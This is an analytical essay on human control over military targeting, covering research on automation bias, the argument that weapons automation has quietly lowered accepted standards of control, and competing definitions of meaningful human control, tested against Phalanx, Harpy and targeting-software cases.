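*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an early-2000s test of a proposed aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. The researchers gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked which missile to send to a newly discovered target. In one of two trials, symbols ranked the candidate missiles. Students decided faster with the ranking. But for half of them it was wrong, because it did not account for a piece of intelligence they had been given, and they made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct ranking.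 A mistake in this test meant sending the wrong missile, not attacking the wrong target. The researchers left the ranking out of their next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

### What improves checking?

Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to help people catch wrong directives. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Those ordered to verify every directive followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect. If 100 of 1,000 targeting proposals were wrong and reviewers missed errors at the same rates, teaching them about automation bias would reduce mistaken strikes from 64 to 43.

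A more recent study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found less benefit. Participants classified samples of light and dark cells. When the AI was wrong, people using it made errors 35 per cent of the time, or 32 per cent if they had been warned. People working alone made errors on 4 per cent of the same cases. The warning did reduce the errors that people carried over into a later phase, from 24 to 15 per cent.

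General knowledge of AI may help people catch its mistakes, but a little knowledge may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it cannot show what effect training would have. The evidence on professional experience is mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged.

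Adding a second person did not help the students in Skitka's experiment catch more of the machine's mistakes. The co-pilot watched the same screen, shared responsibility with the pilot and had multiplication problems to do. Two reviewers who work separately from different sources might do better, but the experiment did not test that. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so pilots who are already careful may be the ones who feel accountable.

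Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of matching faces to photographs, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only when people have good grounds for their own answer. It may also be better not to ask them to reconsider. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes earlier research in which combining separate human and algorithmic ratings gave better results than either alone. A headquarters could likewise keep the two judgments separate and send every disagreement to someone with fresh information.

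There is only weak evidence that explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not make the team more accurate. According to the abstract of the Israeli study, explanations led people to evaluate more thoughtfully and also reduced aversion. But being more willing to approve proposals is an improvement only if the proposals are right, so a test of explanations needs to count the wrong proposals that people approve.

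### Can a reviewer make a good system worse?

Suppose software identifies 1,000 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but also overturns 10 per cent of the 950 correct answers. That adds 95 new errors, so the total rises from 50 to 105. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 40 correct answers, or about 4 per cent of them.

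In Skitka's first experiment, the aid alone was right on 88 of 100 events, and students using it averaged 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so their corrections and mistakes nearly cancelled out. Students without the aid did worse, averaging 83.68. Anyone who judged the system by its total score would therefore keep the aid and might well remove the person.

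That conclusion holds only if all errors are equally serious. When a reviewer can only veto proposed attacks, a wrong veto lets a target survive, at least for now, while a wrong approval may kill civilians. Rejecting several good proposals to stop one bad one can make sense, particularly when the attack can wait. Air defence is harder because wrongly rejecting a missile warning may kill the crew, as Patriot's operators knew.

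Better software can also make its users less vigilant. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of them, 20 mistaken strikes result. If better software cuts the wrong proposals to 20 but reviewers come to miss four-fifths of them, 16 still result.

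### How far do laboratory results apply to combat?

None of these percentages is a good estimate of how many errors a real targeting staff would miss. Researchers have to plant errors often enough to count them, and in Holbrook's experiments the robot was no better than chance, whereas a reviewer in a headquarters might see hundreds of sound proposals before a bad one. Holbrook's team say their task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made them less careful than real reviewers, but they did not face exhaustion, fear or a commander waiting for an answer.

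Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because both groups did the same artificial task. They still need care when the advice is only a verdict, such as "enemy", because an error may be much harder to see in the fuller case for an attack that the Maven Smart System can supply.

The experiments also start when a recommendation reaches a reviewer, who can often see the alternatives. A War on the Rocks (2026) article argues that when institutions value speed and throughput above deliberation, AI-enabled work can narrow the options before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. A reviewer might then correctly approve every target on the list without learning that the software had left out a less harmful way to achieve the same aim.

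## Has human control been given up step by step?

When software has already narrowed a target list, the reviewer who approves it has less to decide than the planner who once drew it up. Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, who study international norms, argue that armed forces have accepted such changes for decades, one weapon at a time, and that people now regard less human control as enough.

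Bode and Huelss use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which may be unwritten or wrong. Bode gives slavery as an example of a bad norm in Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss describe how a norm could form. An armed force automates a task for a practical reason, such as people being too slow at it. Crews train with the new system, other states buy it, and it becomes the usual way to do the job. Bode and Huelss call the resulting sense of what works a procedural norm, as distinct from a fundamental norm about what is morally right. Over time, what is efficient can also come to seem legitimate. They call this "silent norm-making".

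Diplomats at the UN have been discussing since 2014 how much control people must keep. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* argues that an unspoken norm makes it harder to create a deliberate one, and that states keep existing weapons out of the talks by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy" systems. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, concludes that reduced control seems to be accepted as appropriate under the current norm, and that nobody intended this.

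The argument makes two claims: that the human role has shrunk, and that people have come to accept less human control. The first could be true without the second, if most people thought the result unacceptable or if the accepted standard was low from the start. Bode and Watts use "meaningless" both for operators' inability to deliberate at the speed of the machine and for control that "has come to mean less over time". But if the only evidence for the accepted standard is what armed forces do, then saying that the standard fell just repeats that the role shrank. Testing the second claim requires separate evidence, such as what states did when someone asked them to set a limit.

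### Did the human role shrink?

The table puts the same five questions to seven weapons and systems, in rough order of their entry into service.

| | Who fixed the kind of target? | Who picked the object? | Time and area after the last human decision | What did that person know? | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo (1943) | The crew | The captain, though the torpedo could turn to another ship | Minutes; the water within range of its microphones | That a ship was there | No |
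| Maverick, locked on before launch (1970s) | The pilot | The pilot | The missile's short flight; one object | What the sensor showed of that object | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode (1980) | Engineers, with limits the crew adjusts | The gun | Seconds to hours after the crew switches the mode on; a few kilometres around the ship | The traffic nearby at that time | Yes, but probably not before the first burst |
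| Harpy (about 1990) | The people who load its library of radar signals | The Harpy | Up to nine hours; up to thousands of square kilometres | That enemy radars were probably in the area | No |
| Harop (2000s) | Commanders and operator | The operator | Often under a minute; one object | What live video showed | Yes |
| Targeting software (from 2017) | People, or software that learns from examples | Software proposes, a person approves | Hours to weeks; one place or person | A full file, or little more than a score | Yes, until the crew fires |
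| Drone with last-stage guidance (widespread from 2025) | Commanders and pilot | The pilot | Seconds to about a minute; one object | What the video showed, sometimes poorly | Only while the link works |

These answers have not all changed in the same direction. The choice of the particular object passed partly to the machine in 1943, returned to a person with the Maverick, went to the machine with Phalanx and the Harpy, and returned to a person with the Harop and most guided drones. The time between the last human decision and the impact grew to hours with the Harpy, then fell to less than a minute with the Harop. If anything, people have become better able to stop an attack, since nobody could recall a torpedo in 1943. A Harpy's crew knows less about its target than the torpedo's captain did, and a Harop's operator usually knows more than either.

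People kept the choice of what kind of target to attack the longest. From the torpedo to the Harop, someone specified in advance what counted as a target. Lavender is the exception, if the Israeli officers' account is right, because it learned its target profile from examples. This change is among the most recent in the table, and it occurred in decision-support software, not in a weapon.

Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian munitions use force without human approval in the last stage of an attack, and treats these reports as a sign that the human role is diminishing. With most such drones, however, a pilot has already marked the target. The pilot doesn't approve the strike a second time, but aircrews firing Maverick missiles never did either.

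Air defence fits the argument better, but not perfectly. With Phalanx, the largest change came at the start, and a later version gave its crew more to decide. For longer-range systems, Bode and Watts find that armed forces delegated tasks gradually, but they acknowledge larger gaps in the public data. The practice has also spread. They cite estimates that manufacturers had sold about 850 Phalanx, 300 Crotale and 63 Goalkeeper systems, and that at least 89 states operate air defences of some kind.

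The answer also depends on which cases are studied. Bode's 2025 paper covers air defences, loitering munitions and targeting software, all areas where automation has gone far. A gunner who once aimed at aircraft and now supervises a Phalanx has lost control over individual shots, while a mortar crew who now fly a Switchblade have gained it.

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy raises several objections in his Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Bode and Huelss's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. He argues that in any automatic mode Aegis fights only as people have prescribed, that they can switch the mode off at any time, and that the system can report afterwards why it acted. He also complains that the book relies on five failures and ignores a far larger number of successes.

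His description of Aegis is a good answer to the claim that the machine has taken over the captain's judgment, provided the captain understood what the rules would do. The successes are less relevant to human control, because a gun can destroy the right missile without anyone having judged the shot. The failures are not evidence of a trend, and in two of the five, missing information seems to have mattered more than automation.

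### Did the accepted standard fall?

Landmines are Bode's own example of a weapon that armies used for decades before an international convention addressed it. They are also an extreme case of leaving the choice of target to a device, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off. If routine use made that seem acceptable, a ban should have been very hard to achieve.

According to a legal history from the United Nations (2010), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by calling for a treaty banning anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year. States signed one 14 months later, in December 1997. The text, published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A charge that a soldier watches and sets off by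 hand falls outside this definition, so the ban comes close to a test of whether a person chose the victim.

The campaign for the Mine Ban Treaty was mainly about the civilians whom mines killed and maimed long after wars had ended. Under the definition in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, anti-vehicle mines are not banned as anti-personnel mines merely because they have anti-tampering devices. Nobody picks the particular victim of an anti-vehicle mine either, so the states were not applying a general rule about human control. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia. These five governments lowered a standard, but they argued for it in public and their parliaments voted on it.

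The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives (submunitions) over an area, fits less easily with either side's argument. Armies had a well-developed concept of these weapons by the end of the Second World War and used them in scores of later conflicts, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The treaty bans most of them but exempts some that seek their own targets. In the text reproduced by the Parliament of Australia, an exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed "to detect and engage a single target object". Each submunition must also have electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation.

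Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is the usual example of an exempt weapon. The negotiators treated a submunition that finds its own target as better than one that explodes wherever it lands. That supports Bode's view that states have accepted machines picking objects. It contradicts the idea that they did so without deciding to, because they wrote the exemption down and gave their reasons. They wanted to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. The exemption also did not lower the standard of control, since nobody chooses what each bomblet from an ordinary cluster bomb hits.

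Groups of states negotiated both treaties outside the UN forum on conventional weapons, where a single government can block agreement. In 2008, states spent nearly seven weeks in that forum negotiating over cluster munitions and failed to agree on a text. Bode and colleagues (2023) suggest that progress on autonomous weapons may also depend on some states leading a process elsewhere. If so, the forum's rules could explain much of the slow progress on autonomous weapons, even if there is no silent norm.

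With nuclear weapons, armed forces have used automated warning systems for decades without publicly giving up the human decision to launch. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself.

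These are political statements that outsiders cannot easily verify, but they show that long use of automation has not made automatic launch a respectable proposal. They show less about the quality of human control, because a president with a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning would satisfy the wording Biden and Xi agreed on. The 2022 pledge is stronger because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

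Bode and Watts are most persuasive about this difference between having a person present and having one who can judge. They point to a 1987 American law that forbids certain missile defences to fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody defined the phrase, and Hawley, the Army psychologist who worked on Patriot, thought that a "warm body" at the console met the requirement in practice. But the law is doubtful evidence about Patriot, because Congress wrote it for strategic defences that attack missiles soon after launch, whereas Patriot attacks them near the end of their flight.

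Commanders and the Defense Science Board both questioned the use of Patriot after its fatal mistakes, so E-International Relations goes too far in saying that nobody did. Bode and Watts make the fairer criticism that, despite some tactical changes, there was no fundamental reassessment of automation.

The way specialists talk about weapons already in service is better evidence of silent acceptance. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe fully autonomous weapons beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says it is difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon that has been successfully deployed. Both may be referring to something more capable than a Harpy, but if specialists don't count the Harpy as fully autonomous, perhaps they have become used to it.

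*Meaningful Human Command* also proposes replacing the standard of meaningful human control, partly because it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them. This proposal would hardly be necessary if that standard had already quietly disappeared.

### When do armed forces take control back?

Armed forces have several times returned decisions to people after delegating them to weapons. Britain gave Brimstone a laser mode that lets a person mark the target, the US Navy retired an anti-ship Tomahawk that might hit the wrong ship, and the Harop gave an operator a role in the search that the Harpy carries out alone. After 2003 the US Air Force required Patriot batteries to get permission for each shot. Such reversals would be rare if habit were the main reason for delegation. Practical explanations account for them better, but they do not all predict the same thing.

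Speed was the original reason for Phalanx. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss expected the pressure to remove people to grow as machines became faster. However, that pressure depends on the target, since a crew needs automatic fire against a supersonic missile but not against a small boat. If this explanation is right, people will get the decision back whenever the likely targets are slow or hard to identify. They will not regain control in general, because missiles are unlikely to get slower.

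Jamming is the clearest reason to expect a reversal. If armies let drones finish attacks alone because jamming cuts the radio link, they should return control to the pilot when they have a link that works. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable already give the pilot that control. But a new countermeasure to the cables would push armies back towards automation.

A shortage of people reduces human control more slowly. An army with ten drones for every pilot has a reason to let software search for targets, and an army with ten analysts for a thousand proposed targets has a reason to hurry their reviews. Either army could undo this when the fighting slows or more staff arrive, but it may not, because by then it will have bought the software and moved its experienced people to other work. By Hawley's account, the US Army had still not rebuilt its Patriot crews' expertise by 2017.

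Of the explanations, cost gives the least reason to expect a reversal. When munitions are expensive, a commander wants someone to check that they are not wasted. As munitions and guidance software become cheaper, a wasted shot matters less, while the pilot's time costs as much as before. A force could still change course if its drones began hitting its own troops. Bode and Huelss add that once one state gains an advantage from automation, others feel pressure to follow, which would make it hard for any of them to go back alone.

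Armed forces have mostly restored human control to avoid friendly fire, wasted weapons and hits on the wrong target. These practical reasons don't depend on believing that a person ought to decide. Restoring control for these reasons sometimes protects civilians too, but a commander whose drones reliably avoid friendly troops may have little practical reason to put a pilot back in control.

The war in Ukraine may eventually provide a better test of habit as an explanation. Armies there may one day have dependable links to their drones, enough pilots, and piloted drones that cost no more per successful attack than drones that search alone. If they still let drones choose their targets, speed, jamming, numbers and cost will not explain the decision, and Bode and Huelss's account will look much stronger.

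## What does meaningful human control require?

A government that wants to set a minimum level of human control has to say what people must do. The usual name for that minimum, meaningful human control, comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper about British weapons. The British government had just told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 its Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system could apply the laws of war properly. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so if that were enough to count as control, the government's promise would rule out nothing.

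The paper called for three things in every attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for attacking a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

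These requirements apply to individual attacks. One attack can include several targets, but Article 36 argued that control is no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

### What the person has to know

People who have developed the idea of meaningful human control agree that the operator needs information, but disagree on how much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reply in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that most weapons in history would fail this test. People have attacked without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call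 back a thrown rock. The test therefore does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre looked instead at how armed forces already use weapons, and asked what the accepted uses have in common. They found three components of meaningful human control. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon. As an example of failure, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

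Because this definition starts from accepted practice, most of what armed forces already do will meet it, but it can still exclude particular failures. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made a conscious decision, but the Army had trained its crews to trust the system when they needed to question it, so their control arguably failed the third component.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) adds the condition that a person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. This is easier to check than most of the other conditions, because an investigator can work out how old the last reliable picture of the area was at impact and what could have moved since it was made.

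Bode and Watts set three conditions for human control: operators must understand the system, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. They want a treaty to turn these conditions into hard limits on which weapons states may develop. They also warn that when a system works at machine speed, a person who is supposed to approve each shot may in practice have only a few seconds to object.

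### What the weapon has to respond to

Knowledge is of little use if the weapon does something unexpected. Roff and Moyes therefore ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out why it acted as it did. They note that predictability also depends on where the weapon is used. They also want a way to intervene, but accept that another machine or an automatic process might have to do it when people are too slow.

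In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that control depends mostly on design. They adapt a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system.

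Tracking suggests a practical test, which is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes. If a commander would call off an attack because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the weapon should break off too, or someone should be able to make it. But people have different reasons. A commander who badly wants a radar destroyed would design a different weapon from a lawyer who worries about the house next door. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors that uses the same framework, points out that someone must first establish whose moral reasons count.

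Neither condition mentions a decision at the time of the attack, so a weapon could satisfy both with nobody watching it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think naming a responsible officer is enough. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and they argue that holding someone responsible without these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

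### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, doubt that one formula can cover every weapon. They begin with the purposes of control. People must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, someone must remain criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and a moral agent must take the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control these purposes require depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini measure it on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which they had already used in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019):

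- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects a target and a person must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets within a mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would have to meet L1 or L2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule based on what the weapon attacks, where it is used, and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, L4 would be enough. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering or learned behaviour, would be reasons for stricter control.

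Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L5, except where the limits on area and time are so tight that the result is plainly the person's own choice. They treat it as L1 when a commander fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do not treat a Brimstone missile that searches an area for tanks as L1, though they call it a borderline case.

### Control over each attack or over the whole process?

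The main dispute is over whether an earlier decision can replace one made at the time of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro as insisting that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roff and Moyes also want human judgment applied to each attack, at the lowest level of command where the law requires it, so a general's order for the whole campaign would not be enough.

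One worry is that the word "attack" has no agreed limits in distance or time. An autonomous weapon could strike objects that match its target profile many kilometres and hours apart. If a state called all of those strikes one attack, a single decision would cover them, and the person who made it would know almost nothing about most of the places struck. This is a good reason to tie control to something smaller than a mission.

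The Dutch government takes a "wider loop" approach, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the state would still owe a duty of care to civilians who arrived after the planning, but nobody could act on that duty once the weapon was on its way.

Others reply that the person at the end of the process often has the least to decide. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) attended military courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. She argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, often in work with no direct connection to a weapon. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) concludes that in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input,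 if the states follow steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapons.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reaches a similar view from its analysis of recent military operations. It argues that controlling only the trigger pull will not protect civilians adequately, and recommends a wider safety net that includes targeting practice, policy and testing. Asking operators to supply the missing judgment at the last moment is also in tension with the reason for using AI. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that people use AI to help them because getting a complete picture would take a long time.

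Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks for permission to attack. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because the designers set the limits on the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

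She is right that the earlier decisions matter more here, since the operator never made one. But the six people died because a rule let the drone fire without an answer from the operator. Article 36's demand for a positive action would have prevented that. Trabucco objects that the demand gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon useful. That objection is serious when a missile is about to hit a ship, but less so when waiting would let a vehicle get away.

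Trabucco also says that Article 36's demand for accountability has no effect on the weapon, because it matters only after the weapon is used. Roff and Moyes would answer that people who expect to face consequences behave more carefully beforehand. Her own approach has a more difficult problem, because she does not say how much control is enough at each stage, or even that all the stages together amount to meaningful control. Designers, planners and operators could all take part without anyone checking for civilians, if each assumes that someone else has done it.

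The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Roff and Moyes want control before, during and after the use of a weapon, and the process Ekelhof describes includes the crew. Asking whether the facts behind the early decision still hold at impact can settle much of the dispute. If they do, a second decision adds little, but the planners' care does not protect a family that has arrived in the meantime.

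### Three cases

In the first case, a warship in open water expects a missile attack. The crew checks that no other aircraft are near and switches its Phalanx gun to automatic, with the criteria set for fast incoming objects. In the second, a crew sends a Harpy to spend several hours searching a city for any air-defence radar. In the third, software proposes a building as a target, and a reviewer who has never seen the file has 30 seconds to approve it. The table shows what each case seems to imply.

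| | Phalanx at sea | Harpy over a city | 30-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably passes | Fails, because nobody knows the surroundings of the target | Fails unless the reviewer learns why the software proposed the building |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes while the crew's picture is current | Fails, because the picture goes out of date | Probably fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Probably fails, because the crew cannot tell whether the attack will be lawful | Fails unless the reviewer can rely on earlier checks by others |
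| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if almost nothing but a weapon can meet the gun's criteria | Fails on tracking | Depends on the software and on who else understands the case |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes at L4, if states agree on the exception | Fails at L5 | Needs an exception at L3, but could pass at L2 |
| Bode and Watts | Fails if nobody has time to question the gun's choice | Fails | Probably fails |

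They all reject using the Harpy over a city, and for much the same reason: the crew cannot know who will be beside the radar. The Harpy reacts to a radar signal the same way whether the radar is in an empty field or a school playground. Its commander may fully understand this, which would satisfy the tracing condition. So a person can be fully responsible for an attack without having meaningful control over it.

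Amoroso and Tamburrini would also reject a Harpy that searched an empty stretch of ocean for an enemy warship, unless the limits on area and time were very tight. That seems strict, since there are no civilians to protect, but they want someone to be able to check whether the people on board are out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered. The Harpy cannot recognise a surrender, so the worry is real, though such cases must be rare.

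Bode and Watts's conditions rule out the Phalanx gun even when the only thing it could hit is a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it, partly because a supervisor can veto its choices, but a veto is little protection against a mistaken first burst. The gun is acceptable because its target is a missile and nothing else is nearby. If the crew lowers the minimum target speed so that the gun can fire at aircraft, there may be people in the target, and an exception for defence against objects should no longer apply, even though the machine is the same and still has a supervisor.

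The scale gives its most awkward result for the software proposal. Approving a single proposed building is L3, which needs an exception, but picking one of ten proposed buildings is L2, which every weapon may use by default. A reviewer with thirty seconds would then have only three seconds for each building. Amoroso and Tamburrini can avoid this result only through their separate demands that operators understand the data and the reasons behind a suggestion, so those demands matter more here than the level on the scale.

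Thirty seconds can be enough if analysts have spent a week on the file and the reviewer only has to compare it with a live picture and confirm that nothing has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow this kind of confirmation for targets that people chose during planning, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that one person may rely on others' decisions, provided the trust is not blind. In the original case, however, software assembled the proposal and no analyst had studied it.

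Those who locate human control in the whole process should be just as troubled by that case, because it includes no earlier human judgment that could provide it. Ekelhof herself argues that the debate should be about autonomous targeting more than autonomous weapons, and warns that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

### Is the phrase too vague to regulate anything?

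Ekelhof suggested in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that meaningful human control may not be the only or best way to describe the human role. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she wrote that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports a requirement of meaningful human control but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement. One potential harm is that governments could all agree to the same wording, change nothing, and treat the matter as settled. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

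Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" always marked work that governments still had to do. Article 36 (2016) likewise says it has always presented the phrase as a way to structure debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini see an advantage in the ambiguity, because it let states with different positions discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. These are good reasons to use the phrase as an agenda for talks, but not as the text of a rule. After more than ten years of debate, a government that offers only the phrase has avoided the harder work of saying what control requires.

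But a vague standard can still work if some cases clearly fail it. The laws of war already require commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, though nobody can say exactly how much harm is too much. The Harpy over a city clearly fails the test of meaningful human control, and so does the person with the light bulb. Reasonable people can disagree about Phalanx even when they apply the same words to the same facts. A treaty would need something like Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules to settle such cases. But states would have to negotiate every exception, and a software update or a new setting could take a weapon outside the rule that had allowed it.

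The United States prefers to say that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trabucco blames such differences in terminology for part of the diplomatic stalemate. Article 36 has been flexible about the wording, and once listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among other terms for the same or similar concepts. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, considers "judgment" more passive than "control".

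"Control" differs from "judgment" because it also depends on what the weapon does after launch. An officer can judge a situation carefully, launch a missile, and have no further influence over it. In practice, the American Directive covers much of what "control" adds through separate requirements. According to Horowitz and Scharre, these include safety features in hardware and software, tests against an enemy who adapts, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, and training.

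"Appropriate" is a more troublesome word than "meaningful" because it sets no minimum. A military could argue that very little judgment is appropriate when a weapon has to act quickly. "Meaningful" is no more exact, but it is harder to claim that a person with no information and no time exercised meaningful control.

### Which limits can replace a decision at the moment of attack?

If people make decisions when they activate a weapon instead of just before it attacks, they must restrict it so that what they knew at activation stays true. Britain accepted in a 2011 doctrine note that a weapon could probably attack by itself where targets are easy to distinguish and little else is present. The advocacy group Article 36 criticized the note for giving no guidance on how to combine limits on targets and surroundings to keep people in control.

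A limit on target type can replace recognising each target when almost nothing else looks like that type, as with a supersonic missile flying at a warship. The limit works badly for soldiers, who may be wounded or surrendering, and for buildings, whose use can change. It also gives no information about who is near the target.

A limit on area can supply that information only if someone has checked that the area is empty or has good reason to know that it is. Open sea and desert are the usual examples. Limiting a weapon to a small area of a city helps little, because most people there are indoors and out of view.

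A limit on duration keeps the crew's knowledge from going out of date. Suppose a crew has confirmed that nobody is in the search area or within a margin around it. Nobody can then enter the area until they have crossed the margin:

safe time = width of the margin ÷ speed of the fastest likely arrival

A ship at 30 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cross a 20-kilometre margin around the search area, a car at 60 takes 20 minutes, and a helicopter at 240 takes five. If only ships are likely to enter, a weapon that stops searching after half an hour is safe in this respect. A nine-hour search would need a margin of 270 kilometres for ships at the same speed. In a city, people are already inside the area, so no time limit is short enough.

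A limit on numbers does less than the other three. It caps the damage, which matters most when nobody can stop the weapon, but it does not make any single attack more likely to be right. If each attack has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten attacks is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the errors have a common cause, such as a local bus that fits the target profile, all ten attacks could be wrong. A limit on numbers is most useful when it matches the number of targets a person has seen, such as four munitions for four identified tanks.

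The limits on type, area and duration must all hold at once. A narrow target profile does not make up for a crowded area, and a long duration gives people time to enter an empty one. When all three limits hold, no later judgment is needed, because there is nobody to mistake for a target or to harm near one. But the limits cannot replace that judgment once civilians may be present. Someone then has to weigh the harm to them against the value of the target, and both can change after activation.

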